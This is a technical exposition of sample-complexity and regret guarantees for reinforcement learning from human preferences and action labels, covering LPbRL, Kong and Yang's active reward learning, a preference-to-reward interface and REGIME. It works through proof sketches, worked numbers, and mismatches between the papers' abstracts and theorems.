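The version for known transitions repeats the same steps in every round. Write Δᵢ for the features of the first trajectory in round i minus those of the second, and let oᵢ be 1 if the person preferred the first and 0 otherwise. The learner first computes the regularised maximum-likelihood estimate ŵ, the weight vector that maximises

Σ [ oᵢ log σ(⟨Δᵢ, w⟩) + (1 − oᵢ) log(1 − σ(⟨Δᵢ, w⟩)) ] − (λ/2)‖w‖²

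over all earlier rounds. The last term is the penalty that keeps the estimate finite.

The estimate may still be longer than W, so the learner projects it. It doesn't simply shorten ŵ, because that could change the predicted answers a great deal. It works instead with

g(w) = Σ σ(⟨Δᵢ, w⟩) Δᵢ + λw

which adds up the feature differences, each weighted by the predicted probability that the first trajectory wins. The projected estimate w̃ is the vector of length at most W for which g(w̃) is closest to g(ŵ). The learner measures closeness with a data matrix

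V = κλI + Σ ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. This matrix records which directions in feature space the comparisons have covered. The length of a vector x weighted by V is ‖x‖_V = √(xᵀVx), and the projection uses the inverse matrix V⁻¹ as the weight.

Around w̃ the learner draws a confidence set, a region that should contain w*. It consists of all w with

‖w − w̃‖_V ≤ 2κβ, where β = √λ·W + √( log(1/δ) + 2d log(1 + tB/(κλd)) )

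and t is the current round. The region is narrow in directions with many comparisons and wide in directions with few.

To judge policies, the learner keeps a second matrix V̄, built like V but from the expected feature differences φ(π₁) − φ(π₂) of the policies it played. The uncertainty u(π, π′) of a pair is the length of φ(π) − φ(π′) weighted by the inverse of V̄. For example, suppose that there are two features, that κλ = 1, and that the learner has made 100 comparisons between policies that differ by 1 in only the first feature. Another such pair has an uncertainty of 1/√101, about 0.1, but a pair that differs by 1 in only the second feature has an uncertainty of 1.

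The learner then discards policies that are clearly worse than some other policy. A policy π stays in the candidate set if, for every rival π′,

⟨φ(π′) − φ(π), w̃⟩ ≤ γ·u(π, π′)

so that no rival leads it by more than the estimation error could explain. The multiplier is γ = 2κβ + α, where α allows for the difference between single trajectories and averages.

From the candidates, the learner picks the two policies with the largest uncertainty between them and runs both. It then adds the answer to its data, the realised feature difference to V, and the expected feature difference to V̄. Restricting the choice to candidates keeps regret low, because a learner that chose the most informative pair of all policies could keep playing very bad ones forever.

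### How the proof works

The proof first shows that the confidence set contains w* in every round, with probability at least 1 − δ. Pacchiano and colleagues take this lemma from Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, who study one-step problems with yes-or-no feedback. A short sketch shows where the radius 2κβ comes from. At the maximum of the penalised likelihood, g(ŵ) equals Σ oᵢΔᵢ, so

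g(ŵ) − g(w*) = Σ [ oᵢ − σ(⟨Δᵢ, w*⟩) ] Δᵢ − λw*

Each bracket is the noise in one answer and averages zero, whatever happened earlier, so a concentration inequality keeps the weighted length of the whole expression below β. Since w* also has norm at most W, the projection leaves g(w̃) at least as close to g(ŵ) as g(w*) is, and g(w̃) and g(w*) are therefore at most 2β apart. This distance concerns predicted probabilities. Dividing by the slope of σ, which is at least 1/κ, converts it into a distance of at most 2κβ between weight vectors.

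Most of the assumptions about people are needed here. The brackets average zero only if the score is linear in the known features and the link is logistic. The bound W ensures that the projection allows w*, and W and B together limit how flat the link can be. The noise also has to be fresh for each comparison. If a person always gives the same answer to the same pair, a hundred repetitions provide no more information than one, but V includes all hundred, so the confidence set becomes too small.

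The learner estimates w* from particular trajectories, whereas its regret depends on averages over trajectories. The second step connects the two. With high probability,

V̄ ≤ 2V + 84B²d log((1 + 2T)/δ)·I

which means that the realised comparisons contain at least about half as much information as V̄ records, apart from a term that grows only logarithmically. Single trajectories vary at least as much as their averages, so V can fall well behind V̄ only by bad luck. This step uses the bound on φ and the fact that the trajectories come from the chosen policies. It doesn't depend on how people answer. The error of the estimate, weighted by V̄, is then at most

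4κβ + α, with α = 20BW √( d log(T(1 + 2T)/δ) )

The learner therefore never discards the best policy π*. The true score of π* is at least that of any rival, and the error in the estimated difference is at most (4κβ + α) times the uncertainty of the pair, so no rival's estimated score can exceed that of π* by more than this amount. This step of the proof needs known transitions because the test compares exact expected features.

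Let u_t be the uncertainty of the pair that the learner plays in round t. The best policy is also a candidate, so its uncertainty against either played policy is at most u_t. Its estimated lead over each played policy is at most γu_t, because otherwise the learner would have discarded that policy. The true lead exceeds the estimate by at most γu_t, so each played policy is worse than the best policy by at most 2γu_t. This argument requires the learner to find the pair with the largest uncertainty exactly.

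The last step sums the regret over all rounds. Playing a pair makes V̄ larger in the direction where its policies differ, which lowers the uncertainty of similar pairs later. Because there are only d dimensions, uncertainty can't stay high for long, and the sum of all u_t² is at most 2d log(1 + TB/d). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the u_t is at most √T times the square root of this bound, which is of order √(dT log T). Multiplying by 2γ gives the regret bound.

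Theorem 1 states the result for δ ≤ 1/e and λ ≥ B/κ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

learner's regret ≤ (4κβ + 2α) · √( 2Td log(1 + TB/(κd)) )

where β takes its value at round T. Because β itself grows like √d, the bound is of order κd√T, up to logarithms and the factors W and B. Pacchiano and colleagues note that known lower bounds for linear bandits are of order d√T, so the dependence on d and T is close to the best possible. The choice of features matters accordingly. Counting every action in every cell of a 10 by 10 grid gives d = 400, while the six map features of the delivery task give d = 6. The number of rounds needed for a given average loss grows with d², so the first choice costs about 4,400 times as much if everything else is equal.

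### What κ does to the bound

The slope that determines κ is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the better-scoring trajectory wins. When p is close to 1, one over the slope is roughly the number of comparisons it takes for the worse-scoring trajectory to win once.

The episode length H does not appear in Theorem 1 because, as Pacchiano and colleagues explain, B accounts for it. B can grow in proportion to H when features add up over steps, and κ depends exponentially on B. If people judge by partial return and rewards can differ by up to 0.5 per step, the logistic formula gives the following numbers. The last column shows the effect of κ² alone on the number of rounds.

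| Steps per episode | Largest score difference | Chance of a reversal | κ | Rounds, relative to one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 4.3 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.0067 | 150 | about 1,250 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.000045 | 22,000 | about 27 million |

Faury and colleagues likewise describe κ as growing exponentially with the size of the decision set. This growth comes from the analysis and may not reflect the problem's true difficulty. The regret bound for their bandit algorithm has κ only in a lower-order term, and Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes prove in *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) that a large κ can even reduce regret in favourable cases.

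Even with a small κ, the constants in Theorem 1 are too large for planning a labelling project. With five features, B = 1 and W = 0.25, the scores of two trajectories can differ by at most 0.5, which is therefore the largest possible loss per round. If δ = 0.01 and λ = B/κ, the theorem's bound on the average loss per round falls below 0.5 only after about 80 million rounds. The algorithm may learn far sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. In practice, the theorem is useful for showing how the number of rounds needed changes with the number of features, the spread of scores and the desired accuracy.

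### Where the printed statements disagree

The abstract gives a different bound, of order SHd log(T/δ)√T. Neither S nor H appears in Theorem 1 in either version of the paper. In the first version, S was the bound on the length of w*, which the conference version renamed W without changing the abstract. S is easy to mistake for the number of states, which has no effect when the transitions are known. H presumably stands for the growth of B with episode length. More seriously, the abstract omits κ.

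The regret bound in Theorem 1 grows in proportion to κ, although a remark after the theorem gives the order of the regret as (W√(κB) + WB)·d√T, up to logarithms, which grows only with √κ. The remark leaves out one of the two parts of the theorem's term κβ. With λ = B/κ, the first part, κ√λ·W, equals W√(κB), which the remark includes. The second part, which it omits, is κ times a square root that contains 2d log(1 + t/d), and it leads to κd√T. A larger λ doesn't remove this part, because the log(1/δ) under the same root remains, and making λ large enough to suppress the other logarithm would raise the first part until the bound grew in proportion to T. For κ = 22,000, the factor is 22,000 in the theorem and about 150 in the remark, so a reader should use the theorem. The paper's second theorem also has κd√T.

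A check of the proof against the algorithm turns up some further mismatches:

- The algorithm discards policies using γ = 2κβ + α, but the proof that π* survives needs 4κβ + α. With the larger value, the first term of the bound becomes 8κβ instead of 4κβ.
- The second step of the proof can also fail, so the argument gives a probability of 1 − δ − δ log₂T, not 1 − δ. For 40,000 rounds and an overall failure probability of 0.05, δ has to be about 0.003. This costs little, since δ appears only inside logarithms.
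- Two feature vectors of length B can differ by a vector of length 2B. The condition on λ should therefore be λ ≥ 4B²/κ, which is enough for the sum of the u_t².
- For the same reason, κ has to cover score differences up to 2WB, while the printed definition stops at WB.

The first three corrections leave the order of the bound unchanged, but the fourth can change its size greatly. If WB = 5, the printed definition gives κ = 150. However, two trajectories can differ by 10 points, which gives κ = 22,000. Anyone applying the theorem should calculate κ from the largest possible difference between two trajectories.

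### When the learner doesn't know the transitions

If the transition probabilities are unknown, the learner can't compute φ(π) exactly. The second version of the algorithm handles this for tabular tasks, which have finite sets of states and actions, 𝒮 and 𝒜, small enough to list. It estimates the transition probabilities from the episodes so far and computes expected features in the estimated environment. It also adds an allowance for each state and action that it has tried N times, equal to

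min( 2η, 4η√(U/N) ), with U = H log(|𝒮||𝒜|) + log(6 log(N)/δ)

where η is a multiple of WB. The construction comes from Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, who study a learner that gets one binary label per episode instead of a comparison. In a task with 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and δ = 0.01, the allowance stays at its maximum for about the first 200 visits. After that, halving it takes roughly four times as many visits.

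A policy's total allowance is the average of these amounts, summed over the steps of an episode. The learner includes it when deciding which policies to discard, so it is less likely to discard a policy that leads to poorly known states. It also includes the allowance when choosing the next pair, so a pair can be worth playing because it provides information about either the person's weights or the environment.

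Theorem 2 states that, with probability at least 1 − 15δ and up to logarithms, the learner's regret is at most of order

κd√T + H^(3/2) √(|𝒮||𝒜|dTH) + H|𝒮| √(|𝒜|dTH)

The first term comes from learning the weights from preferences, and the other two come from learning the transitions. Pacchiano and colleagues call the first the leading term, but all three grow like √T, so which is largest depends on the task. With 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and 5 features, the second and third terms are about 2,000√T and 2,800√T. The first is only about 21√T if κ is 4.3, but 110,000√T if κ is 22,000. The hidden constants make this comparison rough, but it suggests that human judgements are the main limit on learning in this task only when κ is around 1,000 or more.

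The abstract again gives a smaller expression, (√d + H² + |𝒮|)√(dT) + √(|𝒮||𝒜|TH). For the same task it comes to about 300√T, compared with about 4,850√T for the theorem at κ = 4.3. Since the number of rounds grows with the square of these factors, the theorem requires more than 250 times as many rounds as the abstract implies.

The proof of Theorem 2 also seems to leave a gap for scores that are not sums over steps. It divides the failure probability among |𝒜|^|𝒮| policies, the number of ways to assign one action to each state. If the state includes the step number, this covers the policies that matter for partial return. It doesn't cover all the history-dependent policies that the learner is compared with in the theorem. Another lemma in the same proof holds for all policies at once and could probably close the gap with a larger allowance. The proof for known transitions avoids the gap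 because it doesn't depend on the number of policies.

### The search over policies

In every round, both versions have to examine every policy, first to discard the bad ones and then to find the most uncertain pair. There are too many history-dependent policies to do this for all but the smallest tasks. With two states, two actions and three steps, the learner can face 2 + 8 + 32 = 42 histories. It chooses one of two actions at each, so there are 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, deterministic policies. With five steps, there are 682 histories and 2⁶⁸² policies.

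Features that add up over steps reduce the number of policies but don't make the search easy. Standard planning can find the policy with the highest estimated score because that score is a sum over steps. But the uncertainty of a pair depends on both policies at once, and it is the length of a vector, which planning can't build up one step at a time. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* notes that the set of policies can be exponentially large even in tabular tasks, and that no algorithm at the time both had a sublinear worst-case regret bound and was practical to compute, so it proposes a randomised one. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) also calls the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues computationally infeasible.

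These objections concern computing time, and the bound on the number of judgements holds regardless. The algorithm for known transitions can also be run on a modest scale, because its proof works for any fixed set of policies, as long as π* means the best policy in that set. A practitioner could prepare 1,000 policies, for example by training them on different guesses at the reward, and compute the expected features of each. The learner would then compare 499,500 pairs per round, which is easy for a computer if d is small. The guarantee would cover the loss relative to the best of the 1,000 policies, so if none of them is good, the learner would not find a good policy however many judgements it received.

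## Learning from labels on single actions: the algorithm of Kong and Yang

Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, learn a reward function from noisy labels on single actions. A person looks at one state and one action and labels the action "good" or "bad". The algorithm receives no comparisons, so its guarantee is not a result about preferences under partial return. Because each label covers only one step, the proof needs no assumption about how people add up reward along a segment.

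### What a label means

Each state-action pair z = (s,a) has a true reward of 0 or 1. When asked about z, the person answers "good" with probability f*(z). The reward is 1 if f*(z) is above one half and 0 otherwise, so the more likely label is always correct. A trajectory's return is the number of good actions in it, and the best policy maximizes this number on average. Kong and Yang give the example of a robot learning a backflip, where a person judges whether each flip succeeded.

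The label has to describe the reward of that one step. A labeller might instead call an action "good" because it is the best one available, and labels with that meaning need a separate analysis.

Someone who has only comparisons can't use the algorithm as it stands, but a small change would help in one case. The following calculation is not from the paper. Suppose people judge by partial return and compare each single action with a reference action whose reward is known to be 0. A good action then wins with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73 and a bad one with probability 0.5. The learner could treat a win as the label "good" and move the cutoff from 0.5 to about 0.62, halfway between the two probabilities. To set this cutoff, it would need to know the scale of the link function.

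### Exploring first, asking afterwards

In the first phase, the learner explores for K episodes without rewards or human feedback. Before each episode, it plans to maximize a bonus for visiting state-action pairs it has rarely tried. This produces a pool of H·K state-action pairs and an estimate of the transition probabilities. The exploration doesn't depend on the task, so the learner can reuse the pool for other tasks in the same environment and needs only new labels.

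In the second phase, the learner chooses which pairs to ask about, separately for each step of the episode. It searches a function class F, the set of candidates for f*. For a set Z of pairs it has already chosen, it measures how far apart two candidates are by

‖f − f′‖_Z = √( Σ over z in Z of (f(z) − f′(z))² )

and computes for every pair z in the pool

b(z) = the largest |f(z) − f′(z)| among all f, f′ in F with ‖f − f′‖_Z ≤ β

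The radius β allows for noise in the labels. In each of N steps, the learner adds the pair with the largest b(z) to Z. Candidates that roughly agree on the pairs already in Z disagree most on this new pair.

The formula for b(z) doesn't use any labels, so the learner can choose all N pairs before any are labelled, and a project can send them to its labellers as one batch. The same pair may appear many times in the batch, and each repetition needs a fresh label, as in LPbRL.

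The learner then fits a function f̃ to the labels, coded as 1 and 0, by least squares. It rounds f̃ to a nearby function f̂ from a finite list and sets the reward to 1 wherever f̂ is above one half. The rounding leaves only finitely many possible reward functions, which simplifies the proof. Kong and Yang believe that a finer analysis could avoid the rounding.

Finally, the learner plans with the estimated reward and the stored episodes, without acting in the environment again. It computes K policies and returns one at random. The proof bounds only the average loss of the K policies, so, as with a regret bound, the guarantee applies to the mixture and may not hold for the one policy drawn.

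In this procedure, the learner compares pairs in a pool, which avoids the search over all policies that makes LPbRL impractical. When f* is linear in known features, b(z) is at most β times a weighted length of the feature vector, and this bound is quick to compute.

### Eluder dimension and covering numbers

The number of labels depends on how rich F is. Kong and Yang measure this partly by the eluder dimension, which describes how long a learner that chooses its own queries can keep getting answers it could not predict from earlier ones. Russo and Van Roy introduced it to analyse bandit algorithms, according to *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021).

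Given a set Z of pairs and a tolerance ε, a pair z is ε-dependent on Z if any two functions f and f′ in F with ‖f − f′‖_Z ≤ ε also satisfy |f(z) − f′(z)| ≤ ε, and ε-independent of Z otherwise. If z is ε-dependent on Z, a function's values on Z determine its value at z to within ε. The ε-eluder dimension dim_E(F, ε) is the length of the longest sequence of pairs in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every pair is ε′-independent of those before it.

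*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) states that this dimension is at most of order d·log(1/ε) for functions that are linear in d features. The logarithm comes from the number of times a feature's value can double, which grows as ε shrinks. For example, if a single feature takes the values 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1 in turn, each pair is independent of the earlier ones, because two functions that nearly agree at small values can still differ at a value twice as large.

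The dimension can also be very large. Suppose only one of 1,000 actions is good and the learner has no information about which one. Each label on a bad action rules out only that action, so the dimension is 999. *Experiment Planning with Function Approximation* (2024) constructs a class on a tree with L levels whose dimension is at least 2^(L−1) − 1, which is 1,023 for 11 levels.

The covering number 𝒩(F, ε) is the smallest number of functions needed so that every function in F is within ε of one of them at every state-action pair. Its logarithm appears because a richer class is more likely to contain a wrong function that fits the noisy labels well by chance.

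Kong and Yang divide both dim_E(F, ε) and log 𝒩(F, ε) by log(1/ε), take the limit superior of each as ε goes to zero, and call the larger result dim(F). For linear functions of d features, dim(F) is of order d. They give the same order for the logistic model, but the constant can depend on how much the slope of the link varies.

The limit causes trouble for finite classes. Both quantities stay bounded as ε shrinks, so dividing by log(1/ε) gives dim(F) = 0, even in the example with 1,000 actions. Taken literally, the theorem would then require no labels at all. The proof itself uses the dimension and the covering number at scale 1/N, and following it through gives a condition that also makes sense for finite classes:

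N ≥ C · dim_E(F, 1/N) · [ log 𝒩(F, 1/N) + log(1/δ) ] / Δ²

Here C is a constant and Δ is the margin, defined below. This form is reconstructed from the proof and is not the printed theorem. For linear classes, both dim_E and log 𝒩 are of order d up to logarithmic factors, which is why the published bound contains d².

### Realizability, margin and non-negative features

Realizability here means that f* belongs to F. The assumption concerns the probability of a "good" label, not just the reward, so F has to describe how the person's reliability varies from one action to another. If a person is right 80% of the time on every action, f* jumps between 0.2 and 0.8, which a linear or logistic function of smoothly varying features can't reproduce.

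The margin assumption requires a number Δ > 0 such that, for every state-action pair,

|f*(z) − ½| > Δ

If the chance of a correct label is always above 80%, Δ can be 0.3. Statisticians call this condition bounded noise or Massart noise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) uses a related condition for comparisons, a minimum gap between the best answer and any other. The basic version of Kong and Yang's algorithm must be given Δ beforehand, because Δ determines how many labels it requests.

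The margin is essential because the reward jumps at one half. An action that people call "good" 51% of the time has reward 1, and one they call "good" 49% of the time has reward 0. The two are hard to tell apart from their labels, but choosing the second instead of the first loses one unit of reward.

Both assumptions are hard to satisfy together when features vary smoothly. A linear or logistic f* that is above one half for some actions and below it for others has to cross one half in between, so the margin assumption holds only if the task contains no actions where f* is close to one half.

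For tasks with too many states to list, the transition probabilities must also be linear in known features, P(s′|s,a) = ⟨μ(s′), φ(s,a)⟩, with no negative entries in μ or φ. Each feature then works like a hidden group of states. The action picks a group at random, and the group determines the probabilities of the next state. If the learned reward is correct on m random samples from a group, it is wrong on at most about a dim(F)/m fraction of that group's pairs, up to logarithmic factors. The learned reward can therefore generalize to states the learner never visited.

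In this linear version, the learner replaces the action in each stored pair with a random one before asking for labels, so people judge actions that the recorded episode may not show. Neither complication arises in tabular tasks, where the learner gives any pair it never tried the highest possible value, so that pair's estimated reward has no effect.

### Why the number of labels does not depend on ε

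Each greedy query of a pair with a large b(z) reduces the disagreement about that pair and similar ones, and the eluder dimension limits how often a large value can recur. After N queries, b(z) is therefore at most Δ/2 for every pair in the pool. With high probability, f̃ and f* differ by at most β on the queried pairs, so they are among the functions compared in b(z), and |f̃(z) − f*(z)| ≤ Δ/2 throughout the pool.

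Rounding adds at most another Δ/2 of error. With Δ = 0.3, a good action has f* above 0.8, so f̃ is above 0.65 and f̂ is above 0.5. The inequalities reverse symmetrically around 0.5 for a bad action. The estimated reward is therefore exactly right for every pair in the pool, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Once the reward is exact on the pool, more labels can't improve it, however small ε is. A smaller ε requires more exploration and so a larger pool, but the number of queries depends on F, not on the size of the pool.

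The number of labels also doesn't depend on ε in the simpler case of a lookup table. A task with 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps has 800 combinations of state, action and step. If Δ = 0.3, asking about each one 54 times and taking the majority answer gets all 800 rewards right with probability above 0.95, by Hoeffding's inequality. This takes 43,200 labels, whether the target is ε = 0.1 or ε = 0.001.

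For the general algorithm, Kong and Yang state the number of labels per step as a constant times

(dim(F)² + dim(F)·log(1/δ)) · log²(dim(F)) / Δ²

so the total is of order H·dim(F)²/Δ² up to logarithms. (The printed formula also omits a logarithm of 1/Δ that the proof needs.) They call this query complexity minimal because it depends on neither ε nor the complexity of the transitions, but they don't prove a lower bound. In the lookup-table example, dim(F) is 80 and H·dim(F)²/Δ² is about 711,000, many times the number of labels that the majority vote needs. The algorithm is more useful when a few features describe the labels, because it can then skip most pairs.

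### What the margin costs

The abstract gives the number of queries as O(H·dim²), without Δ. Omitting Δ is reasonable if it is a fixed constant of moderate size, which Kong and Yang consider typical, but 1/Δ² can easily become the largest factor. The last column below gives H·dim²/Δ² for a task with 10 steps and dim = 5. It leaves out logarithms and the constant, whose value the paper doesn't give.

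| Chance of a correct label for the least clear action | Δ | 1/Δ² | H·dim²/Δ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.3 | 11 | 2,800 |
| 0.60 | 0.1 | 100 | 25,000 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 400 | 100,000 |
| 0.52 | 0.02 | 2,500 | 625,000 |

The margin depends only on the least clear action, so anyone applying the bound should look for borderline cases instead of measuring average agreement among labellers.

Kong and Yang's algorithm only needs to learn whether each probability is above or below one half, and it learns this fastest when the labels are nearly certain. Near-certain labels raise κ in the bound of Pacchiano and colleagues, whose learner has to estimate the size of score differences.

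The number of episodes does depend on ε. In the tabular case it is of order

H⁴·|𝒮||𝒜|/ε² + H³·|𝒮|²|𝒜|/ε

up to logarithms. For the task with 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps and ε = 0.1, which is 1% of the highest possible return, this comes to about 96 million episodes. The linear version needs of order |𝒜|²·d⁵·dim(F)³·H⁴/ε² episodes, or about 6 trillion for 4 actions, 10 steps and d = dim(F) = 5. Such numbers suit a fast simulator at best, and the guarantee gives little comfort to someone with a physical robot.

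Kong and Yang offer a version for tabular tasks with already recorded episodes, which skips exploration and needs a number of labels of the same order. Its pessimistic planner lowers the estimated value of rarely recorded actions. The loss is small only if the recordings often include the state-action pairs that the best policy visits.

### The simulations

Kong and Yang tested the algorithm on random tasks with two steps, 20 states and a response model linear in five features. They simulated the teacher with a program that gave each answer with the probability the model assigned to it, so realizability held. To obtain a given margin, they removed the states that violated it. They averaged the results over 100 trials.

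With Δ = 0.05, the algorithm needed about 70 labels to find a policy within 0.02 of the best one. A passive version, which drew its queries uniformly from the same pool, needed about 200. The active version needed about 150 labels to get within 0.01, compared with 2,000 environment steps of exploration.

Another experiment fixed the number of labels at 100 and varied the margin. The average loss was 0.05 at Δ = 0.02, 0.02 at Δ = 0.05 and 0.005 at Δ = 0.1. The loss fell as the margin grew, which agrees with the theorem. But removing different states to vary the margin also changes the task, so the margin may not explain the whole difference.

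These counts are far below the bound. For two steps, five features and Δ = 0.05, H·dim²/Δ² is 20,000, before the constant and logarithms. Seventy labels can't establish every reward when some labels are right only 55% of the time, so the learner evidently found good policies with some rewards still wrong. In this range, accuracy does depend on the number of labels, since halving the loss took about twice as many. The theorem's bound doesn't depend on ε, but it applies to a much larger number of labels, at which every reward in the pool is correct.

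The simulations support the choice of queries, then, but they don't test whether real people satisfy the assumptions.

### Graded rewards and borderline actions

Labels that say only "good" or "bad" can't express graded rewards. Suppose one route has two actions worth 1 each and another has a single action worth 10. If people label all three actions "good" and everything else "bad", the algorithm chooses the first route, and more labels only reinforce this mistake.

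An appendix extends the method to rewards of 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1. The labeller answers with one of these values, and the average answer must be closer to the true reward than to any other value. A labeller who avoids the ends of the scale can break this condition. With n = 10, for example, if the average answer is 0.93 for an action whose true reward is 1, the learner assigns the action a reward of 0.9.

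Kong and Yang state the same bounds for this extension, where Δ is now the distance from the nearest boundary between two levels. But the levels are 1/n apart, so Δ can't exceed 1/(2n), and 1/Δ² is at least 4n². This minimum is 16 for the labels "bad", "average" and "good", and 400 for n = 10.

This also reintroduces ε if rewards are continuous and the learner approximates them by levels. Rounding each reward to the nearest level can reduce the value by up to H/n, so a loss of at most ε requires n to be about H/ε. Then 1/Δ² is at least 4H²/ε². This estimate is derived from the extension and is not a result in the paper. It is optimistic because continuous rewards can also fall exactly on a boundary, where the margin is zero.

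Even with two reward levels, the margin Δ may be unknown. In another appendix, the learner first guesses Δ = 1/2 and runs the whole algorithm. It accepts the guess if every fitted probability in the pool is more than half the guessed margin away from one half. Otherwise it halves the guess and runs the algorithm again with a new, larger batch of labels. The bounds keep the same order, up to logarithmic factors. The explanation in the text gives the test correctly, but the printed pseudocode has it backwards and rejects a guess when a fitted probability is far enough from one half.

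If some actions have no margin, this procedure may never accept a guess. For this case, Kong and Yang replace the margin with a weaker "low noise" condition, which allows borderline actions as long as the learner rarely meets them. Under every policy, the chance of meeting a pair whose f* is within x of one half must be below c·x^α, for constants c > 0 and α between 0 and 1.

Under this condition, the bound on labels depends on ε again. The learner sets Δ to (cK)^(−1/α), so that only a few pairs in the pool are likely to fall inside the margin. In the most favourable case, α = 1, the bound is of order H·dim(F)²·K², although the pool contains only H·K pairs. Since K grows like 1/ε², halving ε multiplies the bound by 16, or by 256 when α = 1/2. The learner may still need far fewer labels in practice, but without a margin the theorem no longer guarantees fewer labels than environment steps.

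## Choosing among the other algorithms with guarantees

The two algorithms described so far are not always usable, because LPbRL has to search all policies in every round and Kong and Yang's learner needs labels on single actions, which a project may not have. Researchers have published about a dozen alternatives, and the choice among them depends mainly on practical circumstances, such as whether a team wants to keep its current reinforcement learning algorithm, whether labellers can answer between episodes, and whether anyone can still collect new answers.

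### The early tabular results

In 2020, two groups published guarantees for tabular tasks. Novoseller and colleagues used posterior sampling, in which the learner draws an environment and a reward function at random from those still plausible and follows the best policy for them. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* points out that their bound is asymptotic. It describes what happens as the number of episodes goes to infinity, so a practitioner can't use it to work out how many judgements to collect.

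Xu and colleagues proved that a finite number of episodes is enough. They assume strong stochastic transitivity, but no particular link function. Strong stochastic transitivity means that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two frequencies. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call this a potentially strong assumption. It holds for single trajectories if the probability of preferring one to another is an increasing function of the difference in their scores, because A's lead over C is the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C. It can fail for win rates between policies, because these are averages over chance outcomes.

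### Keeping an existing reward-based algorithm

A team may already have an algorithm that learns from numerical rewards. The preference-to-reward interface in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* sits between that algorithm and the labellers and turns comparisons into rewards. It starts with a class of candidate reward functions, which must contain the true one, and a reference trajectory τ₀ from a random policy. Whenever the algorithm wants the reward of a trajectory τ, the interface does the following:

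1. If it has labelled τ before, it returns the same number.
2. Otherwise, it checks the candidates that remain. If they agree on r(τ) − r(τ₀) to within a tolerance 2ε₀, it returns the difference that one of them gives, without asking anyone.
3. If they disagree by more, people compare τ with τ₀ m times. The interface returns the difference for which the link function best matches the fraction of wins.
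4. It then removes every candidate whose squared errors on the trajectories judged by people add up to more than a fixed limit.

All rewards are relative to τ₀, a constant shift that is harmless when every episode has the same length.

The underlying algorithm must tolerate small errors in its rewards. Write g(ε) for the largest error with which it still finds an ε-optimal policy. The theorem then says that the algorithm needs no more episodes than it would with true rewards, and that the number of judgements is of order

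κ²·d² / g(ε)²

up to logarithms, where d is the eluder dimension of the candidate class after adding constant shifts. The number of judgements grows as ε shrinks, because g(ε) shrinks too.

Most standard algorithms need a reward after every action. To use one of these, people have to compare single state-action pairs, so τ and τ₀ now stand for such pairs. For tabular tasks, the paper uses UCBVI-BF, which adds a bonus for rarely tried actions. It needs of order H³|𝒮||𝒜|/ε² episodes and H²|𝒮|²|𝒜|²κ²/ε² judgements, and it runs in polynomial time. With 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, this comes to 8 million episodes. Rewards between 0 and 1 give κ ≈ 5.1 for single steps, so it needs about 1.7 billion judgements, or about 20 for every step the learner takes. For comparison, OpenAI trained its language model InstructGPT on about 30,000 instances of human feedback, according to *Making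 RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*.

The interface needs this many judgements largely because it is so general. Estimating each of the 80 rewards separately to within ε/H would take about 80 times fewer, by a short calculation that is not in the paper. The interface is more useful when a few features determine the reward, because it can then infer most rewards without collecting judgements on them. Even then, it needs the same comparison repeated many times. With five features, δ = 0.05 and the same H and ε, the formula for m gives about 24 million comparisons of each pair, ignoring constants. These must be independent, so they would have to come from many different people.

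The paper also considers asking people to rank K trajectories at once, which can reduce the number of questions by a factor of about K. It suggests, however, that this saving may be an artefact of the ranking model. A person ranking several copies of the same two trajectories would probably not judge each pair of copies independently.

The dimension d needs care as well. For linear rewards, adding constant shifts barely changes it. For a general class, the paper only shows that the new dimension is at most of order H·d₀^1.5/ε₀, where d₀ is the original dimension. Since ε₀ is half of g(ε), inserting this into the theorem gives a bound that grows like 1/g(ε)⁴ instead of 1/g(ε)². (This combination is a derivation from the paper's results.)

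If people compare full trajectories, the underlying algorithm has to learn from one reward per episode. The paper uses OMLE, which keeps all models of the environment that fit the data well and follows the best policy for the most favourable one. The score can then be any function of the trajectory in a known class, not only a sum of rewards. With the interface, the number of judgements grows with the cube of the eluder dimension. P-OMLE, a version that fits the comparisons directly, reduces this to linear growth:

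H²·κ²·d·log(number of candidate rewards) / ε²

But P-OMLE requires a judgement in every round, so the number it needs also depends on how hard the transitions are to learn. It must also find the best combination of policy, reward function and transition model in each round, which is hard in general.

### Collecting trajectories before asking anyone

LPbRL and P-OMLE need a labeller's answer in every round, so the labellers and the learner have to wait for each other. REGIME, the algorithm of Zhan and colleagues, avoids this by finishing all interaction with the environment before asking for any labels.

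The algorithm first explores without rewards until its model of the transitions is accurate on average under every policy. It then chooses N pairs of policies one at a time, using the same uncertainty measure as LPbRL to find the pair whose expected features differ most in directions that earlier pairs have not covered. These choices don't depend on the labellers' answers, so the algorithm can run all the policies and send all N pairs of trajectories to labellers in one batch. It then fits the reward weights by maximum likelihood and returns the policy with the highest estimated return.

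The reward at each step must be linear in d known features. With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned policy is ε-optimal once N is of order

λ·κ²·B²·R²·H⁴·d²·log(1/δ) / ε², with λ ≥ 4HR²

where R and B bound the lengths of the feature and weight vectors at each step. This guarantee covers a single policy, not a mixture, so the learner doesn't risk an unlucky draw. Neither the number of states nor the number of actions appears, because learning the transitions takes only episodes. The same trajectories can also serve for another task with the same features, with new labels.

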